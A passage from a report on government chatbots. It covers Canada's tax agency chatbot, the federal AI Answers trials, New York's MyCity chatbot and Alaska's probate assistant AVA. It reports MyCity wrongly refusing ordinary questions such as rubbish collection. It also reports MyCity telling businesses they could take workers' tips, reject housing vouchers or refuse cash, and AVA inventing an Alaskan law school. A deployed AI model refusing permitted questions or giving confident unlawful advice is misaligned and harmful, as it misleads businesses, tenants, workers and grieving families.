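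The auditors also re-examined a sample of 51 of the agency's quality reviews and found them too generous. The agency's reviewers had rated all the business-tax calls in the sample accurate and complete, but the auditors judged 90% of them accurate and only 50% complete. In another case, a reviewer passed a call after checking one answer, although the agent's other answers were wrong. Accuracy and completeness together made up 9% of an agent's performance score, compared with 45% for call length and keeping to schedule.

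The agency promised to review these criteria by September 2026. In the meantime, the Canada Revenue Agency's *Update on contact centres for the 2026 tax-filing season* (2026) put its agents' accuracy at 92%, again by its own assessment. Almost all the published accuracy figures for Canada's generative chatbots also come from the bodies that run them, so they call for the same caution.

### The agency's generative chatbot

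Charlie became a generative chatbot more gradually than Nardi's date of November 2025 suggests. The Canada Revenue Agency's *Standing Committee on Public Accounts (PACP)* (2025), briefing notes for a hearing that October, states that a generative beta answered more than 1.5 million questions between April and August. Chat volume was 243% higher than in the same months of 2024. The notes describe the November release as an expansion from about 6,000 of the agency's web pages to more than 18,000.

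The expansion addressed Charlie's main weakness. The Canada Revenue Agency's *CRA responsiveness doubled as the 100-Day Service Improvement Plan reaches completion* (2025) announced in December that the chatbot could now handle more complex business questions, including those about tax credits and compliance. The chatbot needed only the relevant pages to do this, with no new approved answers.

Finding the right page may get harder as the collection grows, because more pages will resemble the question without answering it. The Canada Revenue Agency's *CRA's online chat services* hints at this problem when it advises users to ask "When are individual taxes due?" instead of "When are taxes due?" The more specific question should produce a better match, but someone who doesn't know that different taxpayers have different deadlines won't know to be specific.

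The chatbot seems to decline some questions that its sources don't cover. When the National Post asked why it had cost C$18 million, the chatbot replied, "The context provided does not include specific information", and suggested contacting the agency. "Context" presumably means the passages the software had retrieved. The wording would puzzle most taxpayers, but the reply is much better than an invented explanation.

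The only accuracy figure, "approximately 90%", comes from tests before release. The reply to Parliament, as Nardi reports it, does not explain who judged the answers, how many they judged or whether an omission counted as an error. The agency added that it could not determine precisely how many live answers were correct without reviewing all the transcripts.

That is true of the exact number, but an estimate would be enough. If about 90% of answers are correct, a random sample of 1,000 would give the rate to within about two percentage points. The agency already reviews more than 100,000 phone calls a year, so it should be able to review a sample of this size. Privacy rules may be an obstacle, because the agency tells users that it does not store their chat history, although its reply to Parliament mentions transcripts. If it keeps no transcripts, it could regularly put a fixed set of questions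 to the live chatbot and have tax specialists mark the answers.

The 2026 results cover use, not accuracy. The Canada Revenue Agency's *Canadians experience improved service delivery and responsiveness from the CRA* (2026) reports more than 445,000 chat sessions and 657,000 questions between 23 February and 30 April. That is about 9,800 questions a day, the same as between April and August 2025, so tripling the number of source pages does not seem to have increased use. If the chatbot was right 90% of the time, it gave about 66,000 wrong answers in those ten weeks, but the true number could be much lower or higher.

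The United States has a similar problem. An inspector general there found the tax agency's data on chatbot performance unreliable, according to *Are IRS Chatbots Really Helping Taxpayers?* (Bramwell, 2026).

The Canadian agency warns users that the chatbot's information may not be fully accurate, is not professional tax advice and is for use "at your own risk". It recommends consulting human professionals or other online sources before making a decision. Users signed in to their tax account can ask for a live agent, who receives a summary of the conversation. But these agents do not handle questions about business income, rental income or capital gains, so people with those questions still have to phone.

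According to the briefing notes, officials can decide case by case to cancel penalties and interest when the agency has given a taxpayer incorrect information. The notes do not mention chatbot answers. If the agency keeps no chat history, a taxpayer would probably need a screenshot to show what the chatbot told them.

Experts interviewed for the CFJC Today story called it risky for the agency to rely more on AI while its human agents struggle to give accurate information. The risk depends on why they struggle. If agents make mistakes because their performance scores reward speed, a chatbot would not have the same problem, but unclear official guidance could mislead both agents and chatbots. François Boileau, the Taxpayers' Ombudsperson, was more positive in June 2026, arguing in The Canadian Press' *Watchdog says tax code is 'completely nuts' and calls for simplification, automation* (2026)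 that the agency could make better use of chatbots, as long as people still make the decisions about taxpayers' accounts.

### The AI Answers trials

A separate federal project, AI Answers, has published far more about its results. It is a generative chatbot for questions about any federal service, including taxes. According to Riehl's *Inside Ottawa's cautious experiment with an AI-powered digital help desk*, it began as a prototype that one person built on a Friday afternoon. The Canada.ca Experience Office, which is responsible for the government's main website, tested it with the public three times between June 2025 and January 2026.

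The software first checks a question for personal details and harmful content. In the Canada School of Public Service talk, a presenter typed a message containing a name and a phone number. The software removed both, did not send the question to the language model and prompted the presenter to rewrite it without them. If a question passes these checks, the software translates it into English if it is in another language, including French, because the team found that this gave the best accuracy. It then searches government websites, downloads the relevant pages and has GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, write an answer. The answer goes through further checks before the user sees it.

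Answers are usually no more than four sentences long, with one link. The designers allowed only one link because they thought a list would leave people unsure which source to trust. If someone asks about driving licences, which are not a federal responsibility, the chatbot refers them to the provincial or territorial government. Users can ask only three questions per conversation because the team found that answers tend to drift as a conversation goes on.

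Michael Karlin of the Canadian Digital Service told Riehl that his team had avoided retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) because the government has more than 10 million web pages, and staff would have to curate the data constantly. He seems to have meant RAG that draws on a collection of pages prepared in advance. AI Answers is still RAG in the broader sense, because it retrieves text before writing. But it fetches pages when someone asks a question, which avoids answering from an old copy.

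| Trial | Pages inviting people to take part | Questions | Accuracy | Fully correct and useful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June–July 2025 | 2 | 1,763 | 94% | 66% |
| October–November 2025 | 12 | 2,866 | 95% | 80.5% |
| December 2025–January 2026 | 112 | 3,222 | 96.7% | No figure |

The trials drew 7,851 questions, and the office reports that experts evaluated 30% of them. It says experts evaluated 800 questions in the first trial, but later puts the share for that trial at 13%, which would be about 230. Only the smaller number is consistent with 30% overall. The 30% also appears to include 174 answers in the third trial that software scored automatically by comparing them with similar answers to similar questions.

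This is still much better evidence than a single unexplained figure of 90%. Its main weakness is that the assessors came from the office and the departments whose services the answers described. The audit of the phone service showed how lenient internal reviewers can be, though these assessors may have known the subject best. The office does not explain how it chose the answers to evaluate, so the sample may not be representative. It also gives no separate accuracy figure for tax, although the first two trials included more than 600 questions about the revenue agency's services.

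The gap between accurate answers and fully correct and useful ones deserves more attention than the small rise in accuracy. In the second trial, 95% of answers were accurate but only 80.5% were fully correct and useful, so about one in seven were accurate but fell short in some other way. Some of these shortcomings may have been minor. In the third trial, the most common complaint was that the link led to a general topic page instead of the specific page the user needed. Leaving out a condition for a benefit would be much more serious, and the office does not report how often answers did so.

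The rise from 66% to 80.5% is too large to be due to chance, even if experts evaluated only 230 answers in the first trial. The increase in accuracy from 95% to 96.7% is less certain. The third trial covered different subjects, including employment insurance, public service pensions and measles, and used some automatic scoring.

The Canadian Digital Service (2025) reports that expert reviewers of the first trial found no harmful answers and that nobody managed to manipulate the system. The experts reviewed at most 800 answers, so the true rate of harmful answers could still be about 0.4%, or more than 1% if they reviewed closer to 230. Either rate would matter for a service with thousands of users a day.

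The office found that answers to follow-up questions were "2% more likely to contain errors". This is a large increase if it means two percentage points, because only 3.3% of all answers in the third trial contained errors, but it is negligible if it means 2% of that rate. The limit of three questions suggests that the team takes the problem seriously. Some users also appeared not to scroll down to the clarifying questions from AI Answers, much as many users in Tlaxcala gave up when they saw a menu.

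User feedback became less positive as accuracy improved. The share of positive ratings fell from 88% in the first trial to 77% in the second and 65% in the third. The office says satisfaction remained strong despite more complex topics, which overstates the result. But ratings are a poor measure of accuracy, because people may dislike a correct answer that tells them they don't qualify for a benefit, and they often can't tell when a confidently worded answer is wrong.

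### Faults in the source pages

When departments evaluated answers in the third trial, they found problems in their own web pages. Employment and Social Development Canada found outdated instructions for submitting forms and missing information for employees about records of employment, the documents that show a person's work history when they claim employment insurance. The Treasury Board Secretariat, which manages the public service, found gaps and instructions that were hard to understand. The Canada.ca Experience Office noted that AI Answers gave confusing responses when the source was unclear.

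Checking a generated answer against the outdated page it came from would not reveal the error, because the two agree. Only someone who knows the current rule, such as a member of the department's staff, would notice it. Once staff correct the page, people who never use the chatbot benefit too. With a scripted chatbot, staff could fix the approved answer and leave the page wrong, or the other way round.

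### Whether wider release followed

During the trials, AI Answers carried a label stating that its answers were for information only and not official advice. A second notice under each answer warned that AI can make mistakes and told users to check. The team had hoped for a wider release in 2026, but in the Canada School of Public Service talk, its product manager described a more gradual plan, with a pilot in the next financial year and a full release later.

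In February 2026 the government expected to launch AI Answers in the 2026–27 financial year, which ends in March 2027 (Canada.ca, 2026). It still gives that date in its design guidance on Canada.ca, where it also tells departments that AI Answers should meet their needs in most cases, so that they don't each build their own chatbot. There is no sign yet of a general release. AI Answers, which has the better published evidence, has therefore stayed in trials, while the tax agency's chatbot, whose live accuracy is unknown, answered nearly 10,000 questions a day in the 2026 tax season.

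## New York City's MyCity chatbot and its unlawful advice to businesses

In October 2023, New York City released a generative chatbot to answer business owners' questions about city rules. Within five months, journalists found that it was telling businesses to break the law, for example by taking a share of their workers' tips. The city kept it online for almost two more years, arguing that live use would improve it, but had taken it down by 4 February 2026.

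### A chatbot limited to official pages

The chatbot was part of MyCity, a website meant to bring all city services together. In *Mayor Adams Releases First-of-Its-Kind Plan For Responsible Artificial Intelligence Use*, the NYC Mayor's Office (2023) promised business owners "actionable and trusted information" from more than 2,000 city web pages, including advice on complying with regulations and avoiding fines. It described the chatbot as a pilot still in beta testing.

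According to the city's register of algorithmic tools (NYC Office of Technology and Innovation, *Summary of Agency Compliance Reporting of Algorithmic Tools*, 2024), the chatbot ran on Microsoft's Azure cloud service and used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo model. The consulting firm Nuvalence built it. The chatbot wrote answers "with references" to the city's business pages, so it probably used retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), but the register does not explain how the software chose passages or what instructions the model received.

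At the launch, Mayor Eric Adams said that the internet is full of misinformation, but that this chatbot could use only what the city knew to be accurate, so people would get "the accurate and correct information" (NYC Mayor's Office, *Transcript*, 2023). Restricting the sources removes one cause of error, but the model can still generate false statements from accurate sources.

### Four answers and the law

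The Markup, a nonprofit news outlet that investigates technology, tested the chatbot and published the results with two local newsrooms, THE CITY and Documented, on 29 March 2024. Its article, *Businesses Are Being Told to Break the Law By This NYC AI Chatbot*, covers housing, employment and consumer rules. Boing Boing's *New York City's AI chatbot advises businesses to steal tips from workers* (2024) quotes the answer about tips in full, and Quartz quotes an answer about rental assistance.

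| Subject | The chatbot's answer | The law |
|---|---|---|
| Taking workers' tips | "Yes, you can take a cut of your worker's tips." | State labour law forbids it, though employers can sometimes count tips towards the minimum wage |
| Tenants with housing vouchers | "No, landlords are not required to accept tenants on rental assistance." | Landlords cannot discriminate by source of income, with a minor exception for small buildings where they or their family live |
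| Refusing cash | "Yes, you can make your restaurant cash-free." | A 2020 city law requires businesses to accept cash |
| Locking out a tenant | It is legal | It is illegal once the tenant has lived there for 30 days |

Rosalind Black, citywide housing director at the legal aid group Legal Services NYC, got the lockout answer when she tested the chatbot after The Markup told her about its findings. The chatbot also told her there were no limits on residential rents, although the city has many rent-stabilised homes. In The Markup's own tests, the chatbot said that funeral homes could conceal their prices, which federal rules forbid. Similar errors appeared in other languages.

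The answers also varied. The chatbot once correctly told a reporter that landlords had to accept vouchers, but when ten members of The Markup's staff then asked the same question separately, all ten got the wrong answer. Even if the chatbot gave the correct answer a third of the time, the chance of ten wrong answers in a row would be less than 2%. But a city employee who checked the question once could have seen the correct answer and not tested it again.

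These tests show that the chatbot got several basic rules wrong, but they do not establish an error rate, because the reporters chose the questions and did not publish a full count of right and wrong answers. The Markup acknowledges that it is hard to know whether anyone acted on the advice, but Andrew Rigie, who heads a trade group for restaurants and bars, said a business owner had alerted him to inaccuracies.

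### What caused the errors

A wrong answer from a RAG system may come from a missing source page, a search that returned the wrong passage, or a model that wrote something its sources did not support. According to *New York City defends AI chatbot that advised entrepreneurs to break laws* (Allen, 2024), neither the city nor Microsoft answered Reuters' questions about the cause. The chatbot's answers provide some evidence of it.

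The answer about tips is the clearest case. The chatbot cited a city page on payroll and tip reporting, and correctly stated that employees who receive $20 or more a month in tips must report them to their employer. It then concluded that an employer is "allowed to take a portion of your worker's tips". As Boing Boing points out, the cited page does not deal with that question. It is unclear whether the collection lacked a page on the tipping law or the search failed to find one.

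This answer also shows why Adams's argument was wrong. The page was official and the facts taken from it were true, but the chatbot's conclusion was false. A scripted chatbot that made the same matching error would have shown the employer approved text about reporting tips, which would have been irrelevant but would not have said that the employer could break the law.

Quartz found the correct rule on housing vouchers on the city's own website, which states that discrimination based on a lawful source of income has been illegal since 2008. The chatbot may have given wrong answers because that page was not among the business pages it could search, or because its search missed the page. Its one correct answer does not show which explanation is right, because the model could have learned the rule in training.

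The chatbot also said there were "no regulations in New York City" requiring businesses to accept cash. It made similar claims that no rules limited rent or required notice of schedule changes. A plausible explanation is that the search found nothing relevant and the model treated this as proof that no rule existed. If so, the chatbot needed an instruction to decline to answer when its sources did not address the question.

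The lockout answer can't be diagnosed because The Markup reports its substance but not its exact wording. The city could have settled most of these questions by publishing the passages the software retrieved for each answer.

### Testing on the public

Adams acknowledged on 2 April 2024 that the chatbot was "wrong in some areas" but refused to take it down. He said any new technology has to go into "the real environment to iron out the kinks". His chief adviser, Ingrid Lewis-Martin, compared it to MapQuest, an early online map service that made mistakes at first and got better (The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active*).

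More than 70% of calls to 311, the city's information line, needed no action from an agency because the callers only wanted information. *Commissioner discusses business portal and chatbot functionality* (citymeetings.nyc, 2024) covers a September 2024 city council hearing at which chief technology officer Matthew Fraser described the chatbot as a first test, in a limited area, of whether software could take some of those calls.

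New York's chatbot failed on questions that any employer or landlord might ask, so a city lawyer with a list of 50 common questions could probably have found these errors before launch. Live use can also reveal problems that staff would not anticipate. The researchers behind Tessa found many of its worst replies by reading real conversations.

Fraser told the council that the city had done substantial in-house testing and "sentiment testing" of how members of the public felt about the chatbot (citymeetings.nyc's *Future updates and expansion of MyCity's chatbot capabilities* (2024)). People can like a chatbot's look and feel without knowing whether its legal advice is correct.

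That is also a weakness of relying on users to report errors. An employer who reads that taking tips is legal has no obvious reason to complain, and the workers who lose the money never see the conversation. Adams's comparison with ordinary software testing leaves out this difference, since a driver sent to the wrong street by a map soon finds out.

*New York City's AI chatbot has been telling businesses to break the law* (Offenhartz, 2024) quotes Julia Stoyanovich, a computer scientist at New York University, calling the mayor's approach "reckless and irresponsible". Jevin West of the University of Washington argued that the stakes are higher because people place a different level of trust in government. The city's small business commissioner, Kevin Kim, had made a similar point at a panel that March, saying that government could not risk losing people's trust "even one time".

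A public trial can be reasonable if it is limited and someone checks the answers. Canada's AI Answers trials also used members of the public, but each lasted about two months or less, and government experts marked a sample of the answers. New York left its chatbot open to everyone, set no public standard for it to meet and gave no end date for the test.

### Stronger disclaimers and narrower scope

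The original page had a small note that the chatbot might "occasionally produce incorrect, harmful or biased content". The page also described the chatbot as "trained to provide you official NYC Business information". It suggested checking answers against the links provided, but many answers had no links.

Within days of the first story, the city made the warning more prominent. In the new text, the city called the chatbot a beta product and told people not to use its responses "as legal or professional advice". When The Markup asked the chatbot whether it could be used for professional business advice, it said yes.

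The warning also undercut the service's purpose, because the city had advertised help with regulations and fines, which is hard to distinguish from legal advice. Rigie told Reuters that "it defeats the purpose" if business owners have to ask their lawyers whether an answer is correct.

The chatbot was still giving wrong answers in early April. On 3 April, the Associated Press found that it suggested an employer could fire a worker for complaining about sexual harassment, and said a restaurant could serve cheese that a rat had bitten as long as it told customers. The next day, Reuters found that the chatbot still said shops could refuse cash and gave the minimum wage as $15 an hour, three months after it had risen to $16. The city's technology office said it expected to "significantly mitigate" wrong answers as soon as the following week.

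That summer, the city replaced GPT-3.5 with GPT-4 and added safeguards, including a message for questions outside the chatbot's scope. At the September hearing, council member Jennifer Gutiérrez said people had still received inaccurate answers the week before about starting a business and finding a permit. Fraser replied that staff had reviewed every time someone had asked the questions in the news stories, and that cases beyond those reported were "few and far in between" (citymeetings.nyc's *Development process and upgrades of MyCity chatbot* (2024)), but he gave no numbers. The review may have been incomplete, because the city's page said it would delete most chat data within 30 days.

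By early 2026, the chatbot told people to ask "an NYC government question only", and they had to accept its limitations before using it. The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* reports that the city had improved some answers but also appeared to have limited the kinds of questions the chatbot would answer.

Limiting the questions made the chatbot more like a scripted one. The model still composed answers to permitted questions, but the software displayed a fixed refusal for all others. A fixed refusal avoids giving unlawful advice, such as telling an employer to take tips, but it also leaves the question unanswered, so its value depends on whether the software refuses the right questions.

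The MyCity chatbot often refused questions it should have answered. The *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025), from the city's elected Comptroller, who audits its agencies, found that questions about rubbish collection, business licences and cash assistance could all produce the reply, "I'm sorry, but I don't have information on that." When the auditors asked how far from the property line a restaurant could leave its rubbish, the chatbot refused the question, but it gave a detailed answer when they asked again.

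Small changes in wording also affected the chatbot's answers. It gave no useful answer to "any summer camp park program for kid 5 year old" but responded in detail when the auditors moved "kid" to the end. Even writing "nyc" instead of "NYC" could change the answer. The auditors warned that this could disadvantage people who have learning disabilities or speak English as a second language.

The city also added new subjects in March 2025, when it gave the chatbot articles from 311 on matters such as parking and rubbish collection. Starting with a few well-tested subjects and expanding from there would have been safer. New York instead launched the chatbot with a broad promise, restricted it after it failed, and then expanded its sources while its answers were still inconsistent.

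### The audit and the city's accuracy figures

No complete official accuracy test seems to be public. The city's technology office told the auditors that the chatbot was 95–99% accurate, had almost no hallucinations and received negative feedback on about 2.25% of responses. In its reply, which appears in full with the New York City Comptroller's report (2025), the office did not explain how staff judged whether an answer was accurate.

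The Comptroller disputed the office's calculation, which divided the number of accurate answers by the number of prompts "recorded". That was smaller than the number of questions people had asked. Using all the questions, the auditors put the accuracy rate for August 2025 at between 84.8% and 92.7%. They added that the office's figure excluded responses it had marked "Room for Improvement".

Both figures may be right. The office may have measured the accuracy of the answers the chatbot gave, while the auditors also counted the people who got no answer.

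The audit also cites the office's finding that the chatbot did not answer 23 of 48 questions it should have answered. That answer rate would be very low if the 48 were typical, but the auditors do not explain how the office selected them. Staff may have picked questions that had caused trouble.

The auditors and the office reported different rates of negative feedback. In July and August 2025, people asked more than 2,200 questions and left 70 ratings, 50 of them negative. The auditors reported this as 71% negative. The office's 2.25% is close to the 50 negative ratings divided by all 2,200 questions, which treats everyone who left no rating as satisfied. Neither percentage measures accuracy, and people with a complaint may be more likely to leave a rating.

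The auditors tested the chatbot themselves, including in languages other than English and on questions it had answered wrongly in news reports. They published examples instead of scores, and did not state whether its answers about tips, vouchers, cash and lockouts were correct by then. They also noted that their results cannot be generalised to all the chatbot's answers. Nobody outside the city government can therefore tell how much the chatbot improved between 2024 and 2026.

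The technology office said it reviewed responses every week and already did red-teaming (deliberately trying to make a system fail). As evidence, it gave the auditors a one-page summary of a test from 2023. It also argued that generative AI may answer the same question differently each time. That is true, but it is a reason to ask each test question several times, as The Markup did. The office's weekly report for August 2025 recorded no inconsistent responses.

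### Cost and closure

The chatbot's full cost is not public. When reporters asked for it at the launch, Fraser said the city would follow up later. The AI Now Institute (2024), a research group that studies the social effects of AI, told the council that the city's master agreement with Microsoft was not in the public record. The Markup reports that building the chatbot's foundations cost nearly $600,000. MyCity as a whole had cost more than $100 million by October 2025, but most of that was for other services.

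Zohran Mamdani, who succeeded Adams as mayor in January 2026, named the chatbot as a possible saving at a press conference about a $12 billion budget gap. He called it "functionally unusable" and said it had been costing around half a million dollars. He conceded that cutting it would not close the gap, but presented the chatbot as an example of careless spending. His spokesperson said that a member of his transition team had suggested the cut after seeing the reporting by The Markup and THE CITY.

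Mamdani therefore gave cost and usefulness as his reasons, and did not cite a new finding about accuracy. The audit, published about a month earlier, gives some support to the claim that the chatbot was "unusable", since the chat feature took more than 24 seconds to load in the city's own tests.

Few people were using the chatbot, either. It received 2,200 questions in July and August 2025, or about 35 a day. Mamdani did not say what period the half a million dollars covered. If it was a yearly cost and use stayed at that level, each question cost about $38, compared with about C$1 for Canada's Charlie.

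By 4 February the city had replaced the chatbot with a notice that its "beta test has ended". Only months earlier, officials had told the auditors they had no plans to move the chatbot out of beta.

Another city department has run a scripted chatbot since 2020. It gives preset answers about after-school and family programmes and averages 2,100 requests a day, according to City & State (2026). That daily figure is almost as high as the MyCity chatbot's total for those two months, although the department may count a click on a menu as a request. The scripted chatbot's subject is also much narrower than the law on running a business in New York.

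## Alaska's court chatbot for people settling an estate

In January 2026 the Alaska Court System released a generative chatbot, the Alaska Virtual Assistant (AVA), for people dealing with a dead relative's property. AVA covers only probate, the court process that gives someone authority to distribute an estate, so it is a good test of whether generated answers are safe when the subject is narrow enough. Court leaders wanted its answers to be completely accurate. They had planned to finish the project in three months, but it took well over a year.

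### Settling an estate without a lawyer

Some property, such as a joint bank account, passes to someone else automatically. The Alaska Court System's *Getting Started* lists three procedures for the rest. An informal probate case suits estates where nobody disputes who should be in charge. A formal case deals with problems such as a lost or contested will. In the third procedure, the person collecting the property signs an affidavit (a sworn statement) instead of opening a court case.

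The affidavit is the simplest of the three, but people can use it only if:

- at least 30 days have passed since the death
- nobody has started a probate case
- the dead person owned no land or buildings, apart from any that passed to someone else automatically
- their vehicles were worth $100,000 or less in total, after loans
- their other personal property was worth $50,000 or less, after debts

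Suppose a woman asks a chatbot how to put her late mother's car into her own name, and it replies, "You can use an affidavit, with no court case, if your mother's vehicles were worth $100,000 or less." The limit is correct, but the daughter can't use the affidavit if her mother died last week, if her brother has already opened a case or, usually, if her mother owned a house. She may find this out only after she has sworn to the wrong form.

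After choosing the right procedure, people also need the right forms. A flowchart from the Alaska Court System lists forms P-315, P-316 and P-335 for people who have the original will, and P-325, P-326 and P-336 for those without a will. People also have fewer options once three years have passed since the death.

### Legal information and legal advice

Court staff in Alaska can give legal information but not legal advice. Dolphin (2014), in *Making the Distinction Between Legal Information and Legal Advice*, a guide for the court's employees, counts explanations of procedures, forms and options as information. Advice is usually an opinion tailored to help someone decide what to do. A person who asks "How do I" probably wants information, and a person who asks "Should I" probably wants advice. (Financial regulators draw a similar line, which a later section covers.)

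The restriction applies even to employees who are lawyers, because a court has to stay neutral. If two sisters are fighting over their father's will, a clerk who tells one of them what to file has taken a side. Licensing rules are probably less of an obstacle for a chatbot. The Alaska Supreme Court's *Order No. 924* (1988) defined the crime of practising law without a licence as presenting oneself as a lawyer and either representing someone or, for payment, giving advice or preparing documents that affect legal rights. AVA is free, and the court does not present it as a lawyer.

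Court Leader's *AVA Test Questions* (2026) contains the court's test questions for AVA, several of which are borderline. This table applies the guide and the court's probate rules to three of them.

| Test question | Information | Advice |
|---|---|---|
| "What type of probate case do I need?" | The three procedures and the conditions for each | "You should open an informal case" |
| "Should I get a lawyer?" | How to find one | "Yes", "no" or "it depends" |
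| What someone can do if they think their brother made their mother sign her will | People can challenge a will in a formal case | "You have a strong case" |

A chatbot can easily cross this line, since "you should open an informal case" is a natural reply to the first question. It can also do so by leaving something out, because the guide warns that staff who mention only some of the options may influence a person's decision. If AVA told the daughter about the affidavit but not about informal probate, its answer would be incomplete and, by the court's standard, not quite neutral.

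AVA's developers had it ask users for missing facts. Cyberjustice Laboratory's *AI as a Gateway to Justice*, a summary of a webinar about the project, gives an example in which someone asks, "Do I need to go to court?" and AVA asks about the estate's value and the type of probate. This should reduce omissions, but the more facts AVA collects, the closer it gets to applying the law to one person's case, which the guide counts as advice. For several common questions, the guide tells staff to "refrain from getting the entire story". A cautious design would use the person's replies only to choose which published conditions to show, and leave the decision to them.

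### False answers from a vetted collection

Tom Martin, a lawyer who runs the legal technology company LawDroid, built AVA. The National Center for State Courts (NCSC), a nonprofit that works with US courts, provided the initial grant. *Chatbots for justice* (Runyon, 2025) reported in February 2025 that AVA was in its final testing phase, but its release was still almost a year away.

AVA uses retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The court's team turned common questions from its self-help material into question-and-answer pairs and checked them before AVA could use them. This made AVA more like a scripted chatbot than most RAG systems are, because staff had already approved answers to many of the questions people would ask. The model could still reword, combine or add to those answers.

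AVA sometimes added false information. NBC News' *Alaska's court system built an AI chatbot. It didn't go smoothly* (2026) reports that when testers asked where to get legal help, AVA suggested the alumni network of a law school in Alaska, though the state has no law school. Aubrie Souza, an NCSC consultant on the project, said the team had trouble with hallucinations whichever model it used, even though AVA was not supposed to draw on anything outside its collection. Testers also found that AVA inferred incorrect legal principles.

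None of the court's documents would have mentioned the law school. A language model keeps what it learned in training, even when it is instructed to use only certain documents. Most US states have a law school, so when the documents had no answer, the model probably gave one that is usually true. Martin worked extensively to confine AVA to the relevant parts of the court's probate documents. The Cyberjustice Laboratory reports that checking the collection "dramatically reduced" hallucinations but gives no figures.

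The team also changed AVA's tone. Early versions offered condolences, but testers said they were tired of hearing that everyone was sorry for their loss, so the developers mostly removed the condolences. They also aimed for a sixth-grade reading level, roughly that of a 12-year-old. That should help most users, but it may be hard to fit all five conditions for the affidavit into such a short, simple answer.

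Using the model costs very little. Martin told NBC News that under one setup 20 questions would cost about 11 cents, which works out to about $550 for 100,000 questions. Staff time cost far more. The court's team consisted of its administrator, its chief technology officer, a webmaster and two or three staff attorneys, and Runyon reports that a first project of this kind commonly takes about 30% of each member's time. For this team, that equals one and a half to two full-time jobs.

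### From 91 test questions to 16

Team members asked AVA 91 questions, recorded each answer and judged how accurate and clear it was. LawDroid then made changes. The published list has 89 questions, and at least two appear twice word for word. Others differ slightly, such as "How do I sell my mom's house?" and "How do I sell my dead mom's house?" Such pairs are worth testing because small changes in wording affected the answers New York's chatbot gave.

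Lawyers had to review every answer, which took too long for the full set of questions. Jeannie Sato, the court's director of access to justice services, said the team settled on 16 questions, a mix of ones AVA had answered incorrectly, complicated ones, and basic ones people would probably ask often.

A short list like this is useful for checking whether a change has brought back an old mistake, but it is a poor measure of accuracy. Even if AVA answered all 16 questions correctly, its true error rate on similar questions could be as high as 17%. The uncertainty is greater still because the developers had already worked on some of these questions. To show that fewer than 1% of its answers are wrong, AVA would have to correctly answer about 300 questions in a row that the developers had not seen. At ten minutes per answer, a lawyer could mark those in about 50 hours, which is too long to repeat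 after every change but seems reasonable once before release.

None of the 16 questions in Court Leader's published version of the short list is directly about when or where to file, although the longer list has several about where to file and one about when to start. A mistake about when or where to file could waste a family's time and money.

### What the court required and what it relaxed

Stacey Marz, the court system's administrative director, told NBC News that "we need to be 100% accurate" with a project like this. She said her staff usually release a basic version of other technology and improve it later. She wanted a higher standard for AVA because people might act on an inaccurate or incomplete answer and harm themselves or their families.

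No generative chatbot can guarantee 100% accuracy, and the court changed what it expected AVA to do instead of waiting for one that could. Marz had wanted AVA to give the kind of help the court's human facilitators give, which involves discussing a person's situation with them. By January 2026, she said the court was "not confident that the bots can work in that fashion", because some answers were inaccurate or incomplete. She thought better models might change this.

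Butler (2026) reports in *When courts meet GenAI* that the court also kept its warnings after testing. On its FAQ page, *Alaska Virtual Assistant (AVA)*, the Alaska Court System warns users that AVA "may make mistakes" and tells them to check each answer against the court pages it links to. AVA can explain procedures and identify useful forms, but it cannot give legal advice, tell people what to do in their case or review forms they have filled in.

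Those links are more useful than a general disclaimer. The daughter who wants her mother's car could open the page about affidavits and see all five conditions. But if AVA had relied on a page about something else, that page might not include the condition missing from its answer, and she would have no reason to look further. Butler says of AI tools in general that people without lawyers may not recognise when a key step is missing.

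The court was still offering AVA on its website in May 2026. Its FAQ says the court keeps transcripts and may ask outside organisations to audit the answers and publish a report. The FAQ doesn't say how many people have used AVA or how often its answers are right, and neither does Court Leader's Advantage (2026), a podcast page about the launch for court managers. The long testing period suggests the court was careful, but without results from real use it doesn't show that AVA is accurate.

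### How far a narrow subject helps

Limiting a chatbot to a narrow subject nearly eliminates some errors. AVA has no material on polio vaccines or parking, so it should not answer a probate question with a page about either. A narrow subject also reduces conflicts between sources, which can cause a language model to make mistakes. Alaska's team could check every text in AVA's collection, which would be much harder with the more than 2,000 pages behind New York's chatbot. Because all the questions concern one area of law, the same few lawyers can review all the answers.

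But people don't know which questions probate covers. The longer test list includes "My husband hits me", a question about whether taking an uncle's truck is a crime, and one about removing an uncle from a dead mother's house. If a chatbot replied to the first with "I can only answer questions about probate", it would stay within its scope but fail the person badly. Under the court's guide, staff should offer a referral whenever appropriate, and a chatbot needs at least a few fixed referrals.

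Limiting AVA to a narrow subject does little to stop users from leaving out important facts. Only the daughter knows whether her mother owned a house, and she may not realise that it matters. Under the staff guide, staff should not state the time limit for a lawsuit even if they know it, because the person may not have told them everything. If AVA applied this rule too widely, it would refuse many of the questions it exists to answer.

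The model behind AVA can also change. In early 2025 the team was comparing GPT-4 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and their developers have since replaced both with newer models. Martin expects to check AVA regularly and to update its instructions or model as old models retire. The court therefore cannot test AVA once and keep that version indefinitely. As with Tessa, a supplier's change could make earlier test results unreliable, although AVA's team at least expects such changes.

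A chatbot may not need a narrow subject to be accurate. Beagle+, from the nonprofit People's Law School in British Columbia, covers everyday legal problems in general. Its developers report that accuracy was 70% with GPT-3.5, 90% with a newer model and 99% after they improved the retrieval, filtered the answers and added legal review. None of these changes narrowed the subject. The 42 test questions described in the People's Law School's *How to test a GenAI chatbot* (2025) could not establish the 99% figure alone, since one wrong answer would bring the score below 98%. The figure may rest instead on staff reviews of more than 5,300 real exchanges.

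A narrow subject also makes a scripted chatbot more practical, because staff have fewer answers to write. The five conditions for the affidavit could become five yes-or-no questions, and a fixed menu would always include the question about the house. The Free Law Project, a US nonprofit, is developing a tool with courts in Ohio, Arizona and North Dakota that offers both designs. People can follow a step-by-step path with buttons or use an AI assistant built on the same court content, as Frank (2026) explains in *A Summer of Site Visits*.

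Alaska might do best to use fixed questions to determine which procedures are open to someone and generated answers to explain them. Menus alone would not be enough, because staff would have to think of each question before they could write an answer to it. In the test list, for example, one person wants to know whether the estate can lease out a fishing permit, and another cannot find a homeless brother who is due to inherit.

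## GOV.UK Chat: generated answers with routing, refusals and checks

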